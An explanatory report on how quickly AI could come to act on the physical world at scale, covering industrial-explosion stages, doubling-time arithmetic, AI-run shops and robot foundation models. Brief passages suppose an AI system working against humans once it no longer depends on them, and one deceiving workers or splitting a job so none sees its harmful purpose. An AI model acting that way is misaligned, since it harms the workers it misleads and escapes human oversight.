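# How fast AI could gain the ability to act on the physical world at scale

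## What it means for AI to act on the physical world at scale

Artificial intelligence acts on the physical world whenever its output causes movement, such as when a robot arm lifts a casting, a valve closes in a chemical plant, or a warehouse worker follows directions from software. It acts at scale when it directs or replaces the physical labour of a factory, an industry or, eventually, a whole economy. Researchers study how soon this could happen and how fast production could grow afterwards.

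The question is hard because machines take much longer to build than software takes to copy. An operator can copy a trained AI model onto more computers in minutes, but building another excavator requires steel, electricity and a staffed factory, and better software does not speed up delivery of the steel.

*Physical capability* is the amount and variety of physical work that people and machines can do in a given time under a given controller. The definition includes the controller because the same workers and machines can get more or less done depending on who or what directs them. An *actuator* is any device that turns commands into physical action, such as a robot arm, a drone, a valve or a self-driving excavator. Humanoid robots get most of the press, but they are only one kind of actuator and often a poor choice. To automate deliveries, for example, it makes more sense to build a self-driving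 van than a humanoid robot to drive an ordinary van.

### One machine, many machines, and an industry that builds itself

Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, as Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. (Binder uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) A video of a robot folding a shirt shows that the robot has good control, but not how many such robots exist or who builds and repairs them, so it doesn't show that an economy could run without workers.

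Factories had about five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That is a large stock, but traditional industrial arms are poorly suited to intelligent control. Binder notes that they have exceeded human arms in precision and force for over half a century, but they could not see, so engineers had to program every motion in advance.

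Customers bought only about 7,000 humanoid robots for industrial and professional use in 2025, the first year for which the federation counted them, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* (2026), a Romanian news report. Many of those buyers wanted the robots to generate training data for AI models rather than to do a job, and carmakers that are testing humanoids typically use fewer than ten.

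Even if both problems were solved and the world had many millions of well-controlled robots, it would not have an industry that reproduces itself without people. For that, machines would also have to mine the ore, smelt the metal, make the chips and the robots, build the factories, run the power stations and fix whatever breaks. The machines as a group would need to be able to copy themselves, but no single robot would.

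*Full automation* is the state in which machines can do every task that production needs, with no human labour. This is demanding, since a robot factory that depends on human miners can grow only as fast as the mining does. The tasks include construction, machining and assembly, but not every job people do. Binder says that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is irrelevant to how fast the machines can multiply.

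*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the standard economic explanation for why this last step matters so much more than simply having more robots. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories can make about twice as much, which economists call constant returns to scale. Today's economy can double its tools but cannot manufacture workers, and the same workforce in a factory twice the size does not produce twice the output. Once the economy can manufacture workers too, it can reinvest its output in more of everything it needs.

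Researchers use the term *industrial explosion* for rapid growth in physical production caused by automated industry building more automated industry. Most inventions never start a self-sustaining loop like this. Electric light changed the world, but having lamps did not lead people to keep buying ever more of them.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Estimates of how fast this could go come either as growth rates or as doubling times, and it helps to be able to switch between them. A quantity that grows continuously at a steady rate *g* reaches *e*^(*gt*) times its starting size after time *t*. Set that equal to two, and the wait for a doubling comes out as

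doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.693 / *g*

One result in Binder's more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) is a growth rate of 0.61 a year, which by this formula means a doubling in about 1.1 years. A continuous rate differs from the yearly percentage in a news story. For example, a continuous rate of 0.693 compounds to a 100% increase over a year, not 69%. A stock that rises 9% in a year has a continuous rate of ln 1.09, or about 0.086, and takes about eight years to double.

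How much the world's industrial robots can do depends on how many are in service, so even a sharp rise in yearly production does not translate directly into a rise in what they can do. Factories installed 603,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, while the total stock grew 9% to about 5.08 million, according to figures reported by DCNews. That growth is only about 420,000 machines, because the other 180,000 or so replaced old robots leaving service.

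Suppose 1,000 machines can do all the work of building more machines like themselves, and none wear out. If their number doubles every year, there are 2,000 after one year, 32,000 after five and 1,024,000 after ten. If it doubles every month, it reaches 1,024,000 in ten months. An ordinary factory that makes 1,000 machines a year would bring the total from 1,000 to 11,000 in ten years.

For the stock to keep doubling each year, annual production has to double too, from 1,000 machines in the first year to 512,000 in the tenth. At the end of any year, half of all the machines are less than a year old. After five years, half the time it takes to reach a million, there would be 32,000 machines, less than 1% of the number of industrial robots at work today.

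People can do much less about a mistake if the number of machines doubles every month than if it doubles every year. If a government needs a year to notice a problem and act on it, it will face twice as many machines by then under yearly doubling, and about 4,000 times as many under monthly doubling. Speed also matters between rivals. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. And the faster capable machines multiply, the sooner AI systems and governments stop depending on people. While humans still dig the copper and repair the power lines, an AI system that worked against them would risk its own supply of chips and electricity, and a government that ignored its people would risk its tax base and its army.

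### Three proposed stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the path from today's economy to one where AI acts on the physical world at scale into three stages. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of AI. They call the paper a rough research note, and several of its important numbers are guesses with wide ranges, but it does propose an order of events and give reasons for it.

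Davidson and Hadshar call the first stage *AI-directed human labour*, in which people do the physical work while AI supplies the knowledge and planning. They put it first because it needs progress only in AI's thinking, not new robots. Most manual workers produce much less than the best ones, and good direction could close much of that gap. Davidson and Hadshar guess, very loosely, that total physical output might rise about tenfold. Many people would also move into manual work because their cognitive work would no longer be worth much, and the stage would end when human workers reached their physical limits.

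*Autonomous robot factories* come next. Firms build robots and other actuators because people can no longer meet the demand for physical work, and automation gradually spreads until the machines can do every economic task, including making more machines. The early robots might well specialise in building robots, because nothing else would pay as well. From this point it makes sense to measure progress by how long the number of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. They tentatively estimate that a doubling would take about a year if AI did the thinking but physical technology were no better than today's.

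The final stage is *nanotechnology*, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. The argument is that small things are quicker to make. Bacteria reproduce faster than animals, and small objects have more surface relative to their volume, so they can take in more material for their mass. Engineers who want faster growth would therefore keep shrinking the machines. Davidson and Hadshar suggest, based on fast-breeding organisms such as fruit flies, that doublings might eventually take days or weeks.

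In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill kept the scheme but renamed the later stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". The second, also known as molecular manufacturing, means building products by placing atoms or molecules precisely.

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where Davidson and Hadshar also posted the paper, criticized the order for several reasons. One argued that the human stage was unnecessary because an AI could take over an old factory and repurpose existing drones sooner than it could talk people through unfamiliar jobs. Another wanted to add a stage for biological machines, in which large numbers of fast-breeding, insect-like organisms would merge and transform, as a caterpillar does, into big working bodies. A few argued that a superintelligent AI might develop nanotechnology within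 days and have little use for large robots.

The nanotechnology objection would change the picture most, but it has the least support. It assumes that enough intelligence can replace most of the trial and error in a laboratory, and nobody has shown this for any technology this difficult. A less dramatic comment seems more damaging. Its writer observed that generalist robots might already be in wide use before AI progress takes off, and gave self-driving cars as a precedent: if human-level AI existed today, it could drive Tesla's whole fleet, because the cars are already on the road. If that happened with other machines, the first two stages would overlap heavily. The stages are probably best read as ranked by what each requires, and one may not finish before the next begins.

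### Why the industrial explosion would probably start later

The term "industrial explosion" is adapted from "intelligence explosion". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". That term now covers any rapid growth in AI capability that comes from AI systems improving AI. The two ideas are separate, and Binder's calculations produce an industrial explosion even though he assumes no runaway self-improvement. Most of the discussion has been about the intelligence explosion, though, and Davidson and MacAskill estimate that the industrial explosion gets about 1% of the attention.

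Davidson and Hadshar expect the intelligence explosion to come first because they expect AI to master cognitive tasks before physical ones. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains that software work is entirely virtual and that AI companies can generate in-house the data they need to automate it. Building and running a chip factory involves a huge range of physical tasks spread over many firms, and robotics has advanced slowly by AI's standards. Physical data is also scarce. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), the speed of future advances depends partly on the supply of high-quality training data, and companies are now buying humanoid robots just to record such data.

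Davidson and Hadshar also expect the industrial explosion to run more slowly, at least at first, and give two arguments of unequal strength. One compares rates of improvement. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while they think robot technology doubles in efficiency "perhaps every 1-4 years". The gains from chips and algorithms multiply, so their combined effect doubles roughly every eight months. That is faster than even the quick end of the robot range, but only by a little, and the robot range is a guess.

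The other argument, about delays, is stronger. According to Davidson and colleagues, training a new frontier model takes about three months and refining an existing one takes much less, whereas building a new chip factory takes years. Ordinary factories are faster to build, but most still take one to two years. A feedback loop that depends on building factories therefore can't run as fast as one that runs inside a data centre, until somebody finds a much faster way to build.

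The physical loop would start more slowly than the software loop, but it may be more likely to keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues give only about a 50% chance that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, because research ideas get harder to find. They give about 80% for the loop in which robots build more chip factories and chips, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots without new ideas. Both figures are judgements that leave out regulation and war.

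80,000 Hours describes two camps among people who have thought hard about whether the intelligence and industrial explosions would happen one after the other. The first camp, mostly from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, expects an intelligence explosion lasting three to twelve months, followed by an accelerating industrial explosion. Its members worry most about a sudden loss of control over AI or a sudden concentration of power. The second camp, mostly economists, thinks that software improvements will only weakly speed up further software improvements and that most of the acceleration will come from chips and robots. Its members expect the changes in intelligence, technology and industry to build up together over five to twenty years, and they worry most about people gradually losing their influence.

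## Acting through people and existing equipment

AI could do a lot in the physical world before anyone builds capable robots, because people and existing machines can carry out its instructions. For example, software that can send an email and pay an invoice can hire someone to paint a wall. Davidson and Hadshar call this stage AI-directed human labour.

*The Industrial Explosion* describes workers wearing phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could follow the job and advise them as they work. It might tell an apprentice electrician that a wire is in the wrong terminal before they switch on the power. With recordings from thousands of workers, AI could also find better ways to run whole factories. On a large building site, it could change everybody's schedule as soon as one crew fell behind.

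AI can also recruit the people it needs. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools) by putting them in charge of small businesses. When its Stockholm café needed a barista, the agent in charge posted the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026).

Many valves, heating systems, machine tools and laboratory instruments already take commands over a network, so an AI with access could use them immediately, without a human go-between. But this equipment can only do what its makers designed it to do, and people usually have to load, clean and repair it.

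### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

Davidson and Hadshar get their tenfold estimate for this stage by multiplying three gains: about 2x from more productive workers, 3x from better-run firms and 2x from people moving into manual work. That makes 12, which they round to about 10. It would be a one-time gain of a little over three doublings.

For the workers, Davidson and Hadshar use studies of how much output varies between people in the same job. In one study, mostly of manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the average produced 1.2 times as much as the average worker. (The standard deviation measures how spread out a group is.) They go up three standard deviations, which gives 1.6 times the average, or 1.9 times based on a similar study. If output follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good.

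For firms, the estimate assumes a rise of two standard deviations, which implies a gain of between 1.7x and 3.7x based on the papers it cites. It stops at two because AI can't quickly improve a firm's physical equipment without advanced robots. The last doubling has no data behind it, only the claim that a large movement of office workers into manual jobs "could easily be another 2X".

### How much can advice improve a worker?

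Through an earpiece, an AI could teach an average bricklayer some of what an excellent one knows, but it couldn't give them the same strength or years of practice. Expecting this to raise the whole workforce to the level of the best one in 740 therefore looks optimistic, unless the AI also knows techniques that even the best workers don't.

Some critics think the figure is too low because it assumes that worker performance follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than average, they argue, copying them would bring a much larger gain. Most studies do find something close to a bell curve, but they tend to look at jobs where nobody could be ten times faster than their colleagues. The pay data is also American. A poorer country might gain more, because a well-advised company there could hire people with little training at low wages, although bad institutions might hold that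 company back more than a lack of know-how does.

### Why two estimates for better-run firms are so far apart

Binder addressed a similar question in his wider growth model and got a much smaller number. In US government manufacturing statistics, the plant at the 90th percentile gets only about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close only part of that gap, because the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that management practices, research, spending on information technology and workers' education explain about a third of the spread between plants. AI could plausibly substitute for all four, but the rest of the spread comes from things like pricing strategy, location and data errors.

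Closing a third of the gap would give an average manufacturing plant a gain of roughly 12 to 15%, and Binder assumes 10% in other industries. Both are far smaller than a factor of three, which is a gain of 200%.

Some of the disagreement is only about which percentile of plants to compare with a typical one. Two standard deviations above the average is about the 98th percentile, well above Binder's 90th. His figures imply that a plant at the 98th percentile would be about 1.9 times as productive as a typical one, near the bottom of Forethought's range of 1.7 to 3.7.

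The two estimates also measure productivity differently. Binder's statistic compares output with all inputs, including machinery and materials. At least one of the sources that Davidson and Hadshar use, a McKinsey report, is about labour productivity, or output per worker. A firm can have higher labour productivity simply because it owns more machines, and better management wouldn't quickly give its competitors those machines.

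The largest difference is that Davidson and Hadshar assume AI could close the whole gap, while Binder counts a third of it. Binder's fraction is also rough, because it comes from differences between plants that people run today, and AI might find improvements that no plant has tried. But Davidson and Hadshar's first two factors also overlap. A well-run firm does well partly because it hires and trains good workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the improvement twice. A factor of three for better-run firms seems too high while the equipment stays the same.

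### Do twice the workers make twice as much?

In a workshop with ten sewing machines and ten people who work an eight-hour day, ten more people could work a second shift and double the output, as long as there was enough cloth. If the machines already ran day and night, the extra people could carry cloth and fix faults, but they couldn't sew.

Much of heavy industry has little room to raise output by running longer hours. Metal and chemical plants typically run around the clock already, and so do most mines. Lighter manufacturing has more room. One rough estimate is that its factories run about 100 of a possible 168 hours a week, so longer hours could raise their output by at most about 70%. The factories would also need more steel, plastic and parts from the industries that have less room to grow.

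Economists often describe this with a production function, a formula for how much a given amount of labour and capital can make. A common version is

output = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* stands for how well the firm combines them. The exponents 0.4 and 0.6 are illustrative, and correspond to an economy in which workers receive 60% of income. If *L* doubles and *K* stays fixed, output rises by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. If machines and workers are harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes, the gain is smaller.

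The same limit applies, at least partly, when each worker gets better, because a person who works twice as fast also needs more machines and materials. If doubling the quality of workers and doubling their number both count as more labour, doing both raises output to about 2.3 times its original level instead of four times. Better-run firms could multiply that by between 1.15 (Binder's view of how much of the gap AI could close) and 1.9 (closing the whole gap up to the 98th percentile), bringing total output to between about 2.6 and 4.4 times its original level.

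That crude calculation is too pessimistic where AI helps workers waste less material or keep machines from breaking down, and too optimistic if few office workers want to become welders. Still, roughly threefold seems easier to defend than tenfold if factories keep making the same things.

Factories might also change what they make. A car factory that switched to making robots could turn the same steel into much more valuable goods, and people could use robots to drive the cars they already have. This makes a tenfold rise in the dollar value of output easier to imagine, but that is different from a tenfold rise in the amount of physical work done.

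### What happened when novices had AI help

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial that comes close to testing AI instruction directly. They followed 153 novices doing hands-on laboratory work, some with help from AI models and some without. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

The groups were about equal in size, so roughly four people finished in the AI group and five in the other, a difference too small to mean much. With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. But it doesn't support the idea that AI advice alone turns beginners into experts.

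The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better teachers. Beginners attempting difficult laboratory work also differ greatly from experienced workers getting tips on a job they do every day. An assistant that people consult when they think they need it is less useful than one that watches their hands and interrupts, because beginners often don't know which step went wrong. No comparable trial has yet shown that constant monitoring would solve this problem.

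### An AI-run shop

In a more open-ended test in San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude model, $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and told it to run a shop. The lab signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff after phone interviews, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes. Luna had security cameras, email and a phone line, but no robots.

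People did more than stack the shelves. Lab co-founder Lukas Petersson said the lab had to sign the lease and help with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The lab also legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post generated by the agent, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. That may be true of orders and schedules, but The Next Web notes that every major decision has followed a human prompt.

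The shop lost money. After about five months it had taken in around $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Rent for five months comes to another $37,500. The agent set a price of $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares up for sale.

The agent repeatedly lost track of things. It wrote an attendance policy and then stopped applying it, and one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to look up its own rules and judge whether the employee was still suitable. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

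The lab's Stockholm café, which an agent called Mona runs using Google's Gemini, had similar results. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and on some days ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. By November the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

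Both businesses show that an AI agent can already find people, pay them and get them to do physical work. They are much weaker evidence that AI can run a firm well. A new boutique can lose money under a human manager too, and Andon Labs didn't expect a profit and had no human-run shop for comparison. But these agents needed help remembering who was supposed to be at work, and a threefold gain from better management would require AI to run ordinary firms about as well as the best few percent of firms are run today.

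### A laboratory that takes instructions from a model

AI has done better with equipment designed for remote control. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, reported that they had connected the GPT-5 model to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to look for a cheaper way of making a protein outside living cells. The model chose which mixtures to test, the laboratory's machines prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next round.

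After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the companies reported a cost per gram of protein 40% below the previous best. People still handled the reagents and improved the procedures.

This is a real physical result, though it comes from two companies with an interest in the technology. The task also suited the method unusually well, since it consisted of thousands of small, similar tests with a clear number to improve. GPT-5 made better use of the laboratory, but it couldn't increase the number of tests the machines could run in a day. Running ten times as many would require building more laboratories.

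### What could happen quickly, and why people limit it

The fastest gains would probably come where equipment is available but know-how is scarce. For example, a mechanic who gets the right diagnosis the first time can fix more machines with the same tools. Factories that close at night could add shifts, and automated laboratories with spare capacity could start new work within days. Most workers already carry a phone with a camera and a microphone, so an AI app that advises them could spread almost as fast as any other app.

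But workers would have to accept being on camera all day and taking instructions from software. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that raising output this way might reduce workers' freedom. They expect the speed of this stage to depend on regulation and on how well people adapt. It would also depend on pay. Davidson and Hadshar aren't sure whether manual workers could ask for higher wages if AI had taken over most office work, or whether millions of former office workers moving into manual work would push wages down.

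Employers would also have to choose between pushing their workers and keeping them willing. According to etailment, Luna gave time off generously, which pleased Petersson, but he said more ruthless models had made more money in tests. Despite this leniency, Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless employees checked compliance themselves. A firm that used a harsher agent across thousands of workplaces could expect resignations and lawsuits.

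Workers can also refuse, which protects against silly mistakes, such as the eggs, and more serious ones. An AI system using people to do something harmful would have to pay them, deceive them or split the job up so that none of them could see its purpose. All of these take time and give someone a chance to notice.

Even workers who cooperate fully need sleep, and a new welder needs months of practice. Once everyone willing to do manual work has a job and good advice, getting much more physical work done requires building machines that can do it without human workers.

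## Whether general AI would bring capable robots with it

Getting AI to do office work and getting robots to do manual work could be two separate problems, solved decades apart. Binder thinks the gap would be small. He argues that an AI able to do every job people can do remotely could also run robots, and that people already know how to build robots worth running. The argument goes like this:

1. Remote jobs, taken together, require the same skills as physical work. Mechanical engineers and animators, for example, have to picture objects in space and predict how they will move. An AI that could do every remote job would also need to react in real time and keep learning as it worked.
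2. The machines are already good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and they have also built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control.
3. What robots lack is therefore a competent controller. A person can be that controller, but this only makes sense where the person can't do the job on the spot. AI could make it worthwhile everywhere else.

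### What counts as a remote job

An AI could be very good at animation, engineering and most other computer work and still be far too slow to catch a falling glass. An animator can spend a day on a few seconds of movement, but a glass that slides off a table hits the floor in less than half a second.

Binder's claim is easier to defend if remote jobs include flying drones and operating surgical robots from another room. An AI that could do those jobs could control a machine, but then the claim is true almost by definition. This broader definition also requires the AI to do more. Systems that write all the software and run most offices could arrive years before one that can do every remote job in this sense, and they wouldn't necessarily be able to control robots.

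General AI might still lead to capable robots indirectly. An AI that was excellent at programming and engineering could develop a smaller, faster program to control the robot instead of moving the joints itself. Binder points out that language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. This argument is more convincing than the claim that the AI would control the joints directly, but it implies a delay, because somebody would have to collect data and run trials on real machines.

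### Can robots manage without a sense of touch?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), doubts that good control can make up for a lack of good touch sensors. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took four times as long. She couldn't pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and she fumbled when turning one the right way round. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles.

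Tesla and Figure, two American companies that build humanoid robots, have said they will teach them from video of people at work. Brooks thinks video leaves out the information that matters most. When AI learned to recognise speech and images, engineers already knew how to record sound and pictures so that a person far away could understand them. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even "minimal dexterity" is more than ten years away. (He has a commercial interest in the question, since his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has to explain to investors why they don't have legs.)

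Binder's best counterevidence is the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable. It has no sense of touch, yet amputees farm and weld with it. One of Brooks's readers similarly cited a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she is a law clerk, and that factory work and nursing need a very different level of dexterity.

Brooks and Binder disagree less than it seems. Brooks is criticising humanoid companies' plan to sell a robot that can step into any manual job without anyone changing how the job works. Binder's argument only requires machines that can do everything production needs, and he expects factories to change to suit them. For instance, a robot doesn't need to grip a screwdriver if an engineer can bolt one to its arm. Brooks himself expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, in different forms for different jobs,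 many with wheels, simple grippers or suction cups.

The hard cases are jobs that nobody can easily redesign. Brooks mentions reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and finding the right object by feel. A mechanic who loosens a bolt behind an engine does much the same. A fully automated economy would have to repair many old machines before it replaced them all.

One way to test whether robot hardware is good enough is to have a skilled person control it and see what they still can't do. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that with the usual equipment the operator feels no force at the robot's wrists, has no sense of touch, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. Judging from videos, Holson guesses that the robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is accurate enough for folding towels but not for threading a needle.

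Surgical robots operated by remote control can do much finer work than this, but they are built for a narrow set of tasks. Brooks says that nobody has yet made a hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for real industrial use. The hardware therefore seems good enough for many specialised machines, but not yet for a cheap, general-purpose hand.

### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

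Most of the recent progress has come from *robot foundation models*, large neural networks trained on varied data to control robots with different bodies across many tasks. The American start-up Physical Intelligence makes some of the best-documented ones. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the company's models makes coffee, folds laundry and assembles boxes using two arms, each with a simple two-fingered gripper.

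Suppose someone asks this robot for an espresso. The model receives the request as text, along with pictures from three cameras (one between the arms and two on the wrists) and the current position of every joint and gripper. Most of the model is a network that learned to interpret images and text before it was trained on robots, so it starts with some ability to recognize a coffee cup. This network writes a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup".

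A smaller network, called the action expert, then produces a short sequence of joint positions and gripper commands, which the robot carries out at 50 per second. The cameras then supply new pictures and the process repeats. The action expert has 860 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with about four billion in the larger part.

The action expert learns through a method called flow matching. During training, the software takes a movement *a* that a person demonstrated and mixes it with random noise *ω*:

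*x* = *η* × *a* + (1 − *η*) × *ω*

Here *η*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the real movement is left. The network learns to predict, from the mixture *x*, the difference between the noise and the real movement. When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise and uses these predictions to turn it into a usable movement in small steps. This works better than averaging all the demonstrations, because if half the trainers reached around the left side of a cup and half around the right, an average movement would knock it over.

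This design also deals with much of the speed problem. At 50 commands a second, the robot needs a new one every 20 milliseconds, which is very little time for a large network. The company's next model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), plans 50 commands at once, enough for a full second on most of its robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a newer plan. The model is also trained to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, so that the arm keeps moving smoothly while the network computes.

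A dropped glass falls about 28 centimetres in 240 milliseconds. Planning ahead is therefore enough for laundry, which stays still, but not for tasks that need reflexes. Engineers can give those tasks to simple, fast control programs that don't need a large network.

### Where the training data comes from

A language model can learn from text that people have already written, but a robot needs recordings that combine video with motor commands. Companies mostly make these by *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records it. According to Holson, trainers typically record a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. A neural network then learns to produce the same movements in similar situations.

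In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a modern vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of robot data. Companies had collected it in under a year, so matching the vision-language data at that rate would take roughly 100,000 years.

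Goldberg doesn't mean this as a forecast, and he accepts that general-purpose robots will come eventually. Collection rates have already risen. *ActionCodec2* (2026), a paper on robot control, cites a Xiaomi model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded real-world movement. That is about 11 years of round-the-clock recording, or three and a half doublings above Goldberg's figure. Closing the gap would take another 13 doublings, or 13 years if the amount of data doubled every year. The recordings would also have to cover enough different tasks.

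Robots may not need that much data, since a model that already understands pictures and text has less to learn. An AI that could do every remote job would presumably learn new skills with modest practice, as people do. Nobody knows how much data that would save.

Simulation could supply unlimited practice, and Goldberg says it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because friction and small changes of shape are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet extract precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Goldberg doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

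Ai and colleagues partly avoid this problem by adding a second AI model, trained on video of people doing tasks. It generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, for example with the fridge door open. The robot's own model then works out how to make the scene match the picture. The video only has to show what should happen, because the robot data shows how to move the arm. The method still needs robot data, but the robot can learn more from a limited amount.

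Their model also learns from failed attempts, which companies used to throw away. People score the quality of each recording from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and the software adds the attempt's duration. When the robot works, its instructions specify quality 5, high speed and no mistakes. Without the labels, the model learned a mixture of good and bad habits from the same recordings and completed fewer tasks per hour.

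### How robots learn from their own attempts

A robot that only copies people can at best do as well as its teachers, and its small errors add up until it is in a situation nobody demonstrated. Amin and colleagues therefore let their robot practise. It tries the task many times, a person records whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.

A second network then learns to predict how long the robot still needs to finish. These predictions make it possible to judge individual movements, even though the person only judged the attempt as a whole. Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take another 100 seconds, and ten seconds later it predicts another 80. The robot is ten seconds ahead of the first prediction, so it must have done something useful. If it had instead dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 120 seconds, it would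 have lost 30.

The researchers call this gain or loss the *advantage*. They label a movement positive if its advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise, except that an expert's corrections are always labeled positive. They then retrain the model on all the data with these labels, and afterward prompt it for positive movements only.

The robots improved with a modest amount of practice. They practiced folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, and then folded about 50% more items per hour. For the boxes, each round had 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. Speed fell after the first round but doubled by the end of the second.

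People still had to judge the results, correct mistakes and put everything back for the next attempt. If every new task needs this much help, human time will limit how fast robots can learn new jobs. But people only have to do this work once per skill, since a company can copy the trained model to its other robots. Ai and colleagues also used recordings from the practised robots to train their newer general model, which did about as well as the specialists.

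### How reliable the best robots are

Amin and colleagues tested the practised robots against time limits, with human raters judging the results:

| Task | Time limit | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Above 90% success |
| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Below 90% success, but output per hour more than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Above 90% success, and output per hour more than doubled |
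| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | About 90% success at both folding and labelling |
| Fold one particular T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 seconds | 97% success |

The company also had the robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. None of these robots had touch sensors; they tamped coffee and folded cloth using cameras and two-fingered grippers. This only partly answers Brooks, because lighting a match or finding a key in a pocket depends on touch much more than folding a shirt does.

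A 97% success rate would be excellent for a demonstration but poor for a factory, where a line handling 10,000 items a day would fail on 300 of them. To reach one failure in a thousand, the robot would have to fail 30 times less often. Practice roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks. Five more halvings would be enough, but the later ones may be much harder to achieve. The kind of failure also matters. Most failures in the box test happened because the robot ran out of time, and finishing a box late costs a factory less than crushing it.

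The espresso and laundry robots were specialists, each with extra training for its task. Ai and colleagues report that their single general model matched them without extra training and was faster at the laundry and box tasks. It also did about as well as specialist models at peeling vegetables and making peanut butter sandwiches. But all of these tasks were in its training data, so the results measure skill more than the ability to do new tasks.

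The most impressive result on transferring skills between robots involved a pair of industrial arms that were longer and heavier than most of the robots in the training data, and shaped differently. The model had not been trained to fold laundry with these arms, but it folded T-shirts about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with them. That suggests a skill learned on one robot can carry over to another. But the operators were new to the task on these arms, so the result doesn't show that the model was as good as a practised person.

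The model could also put a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person talked it through the steps, and those instructions could then be used to train it to do the task alone. This is close to the capability Binder's argument depends on, since a general AI could give the instructions. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the researchers describe the results as "early signs" of the ability to recombine skills.

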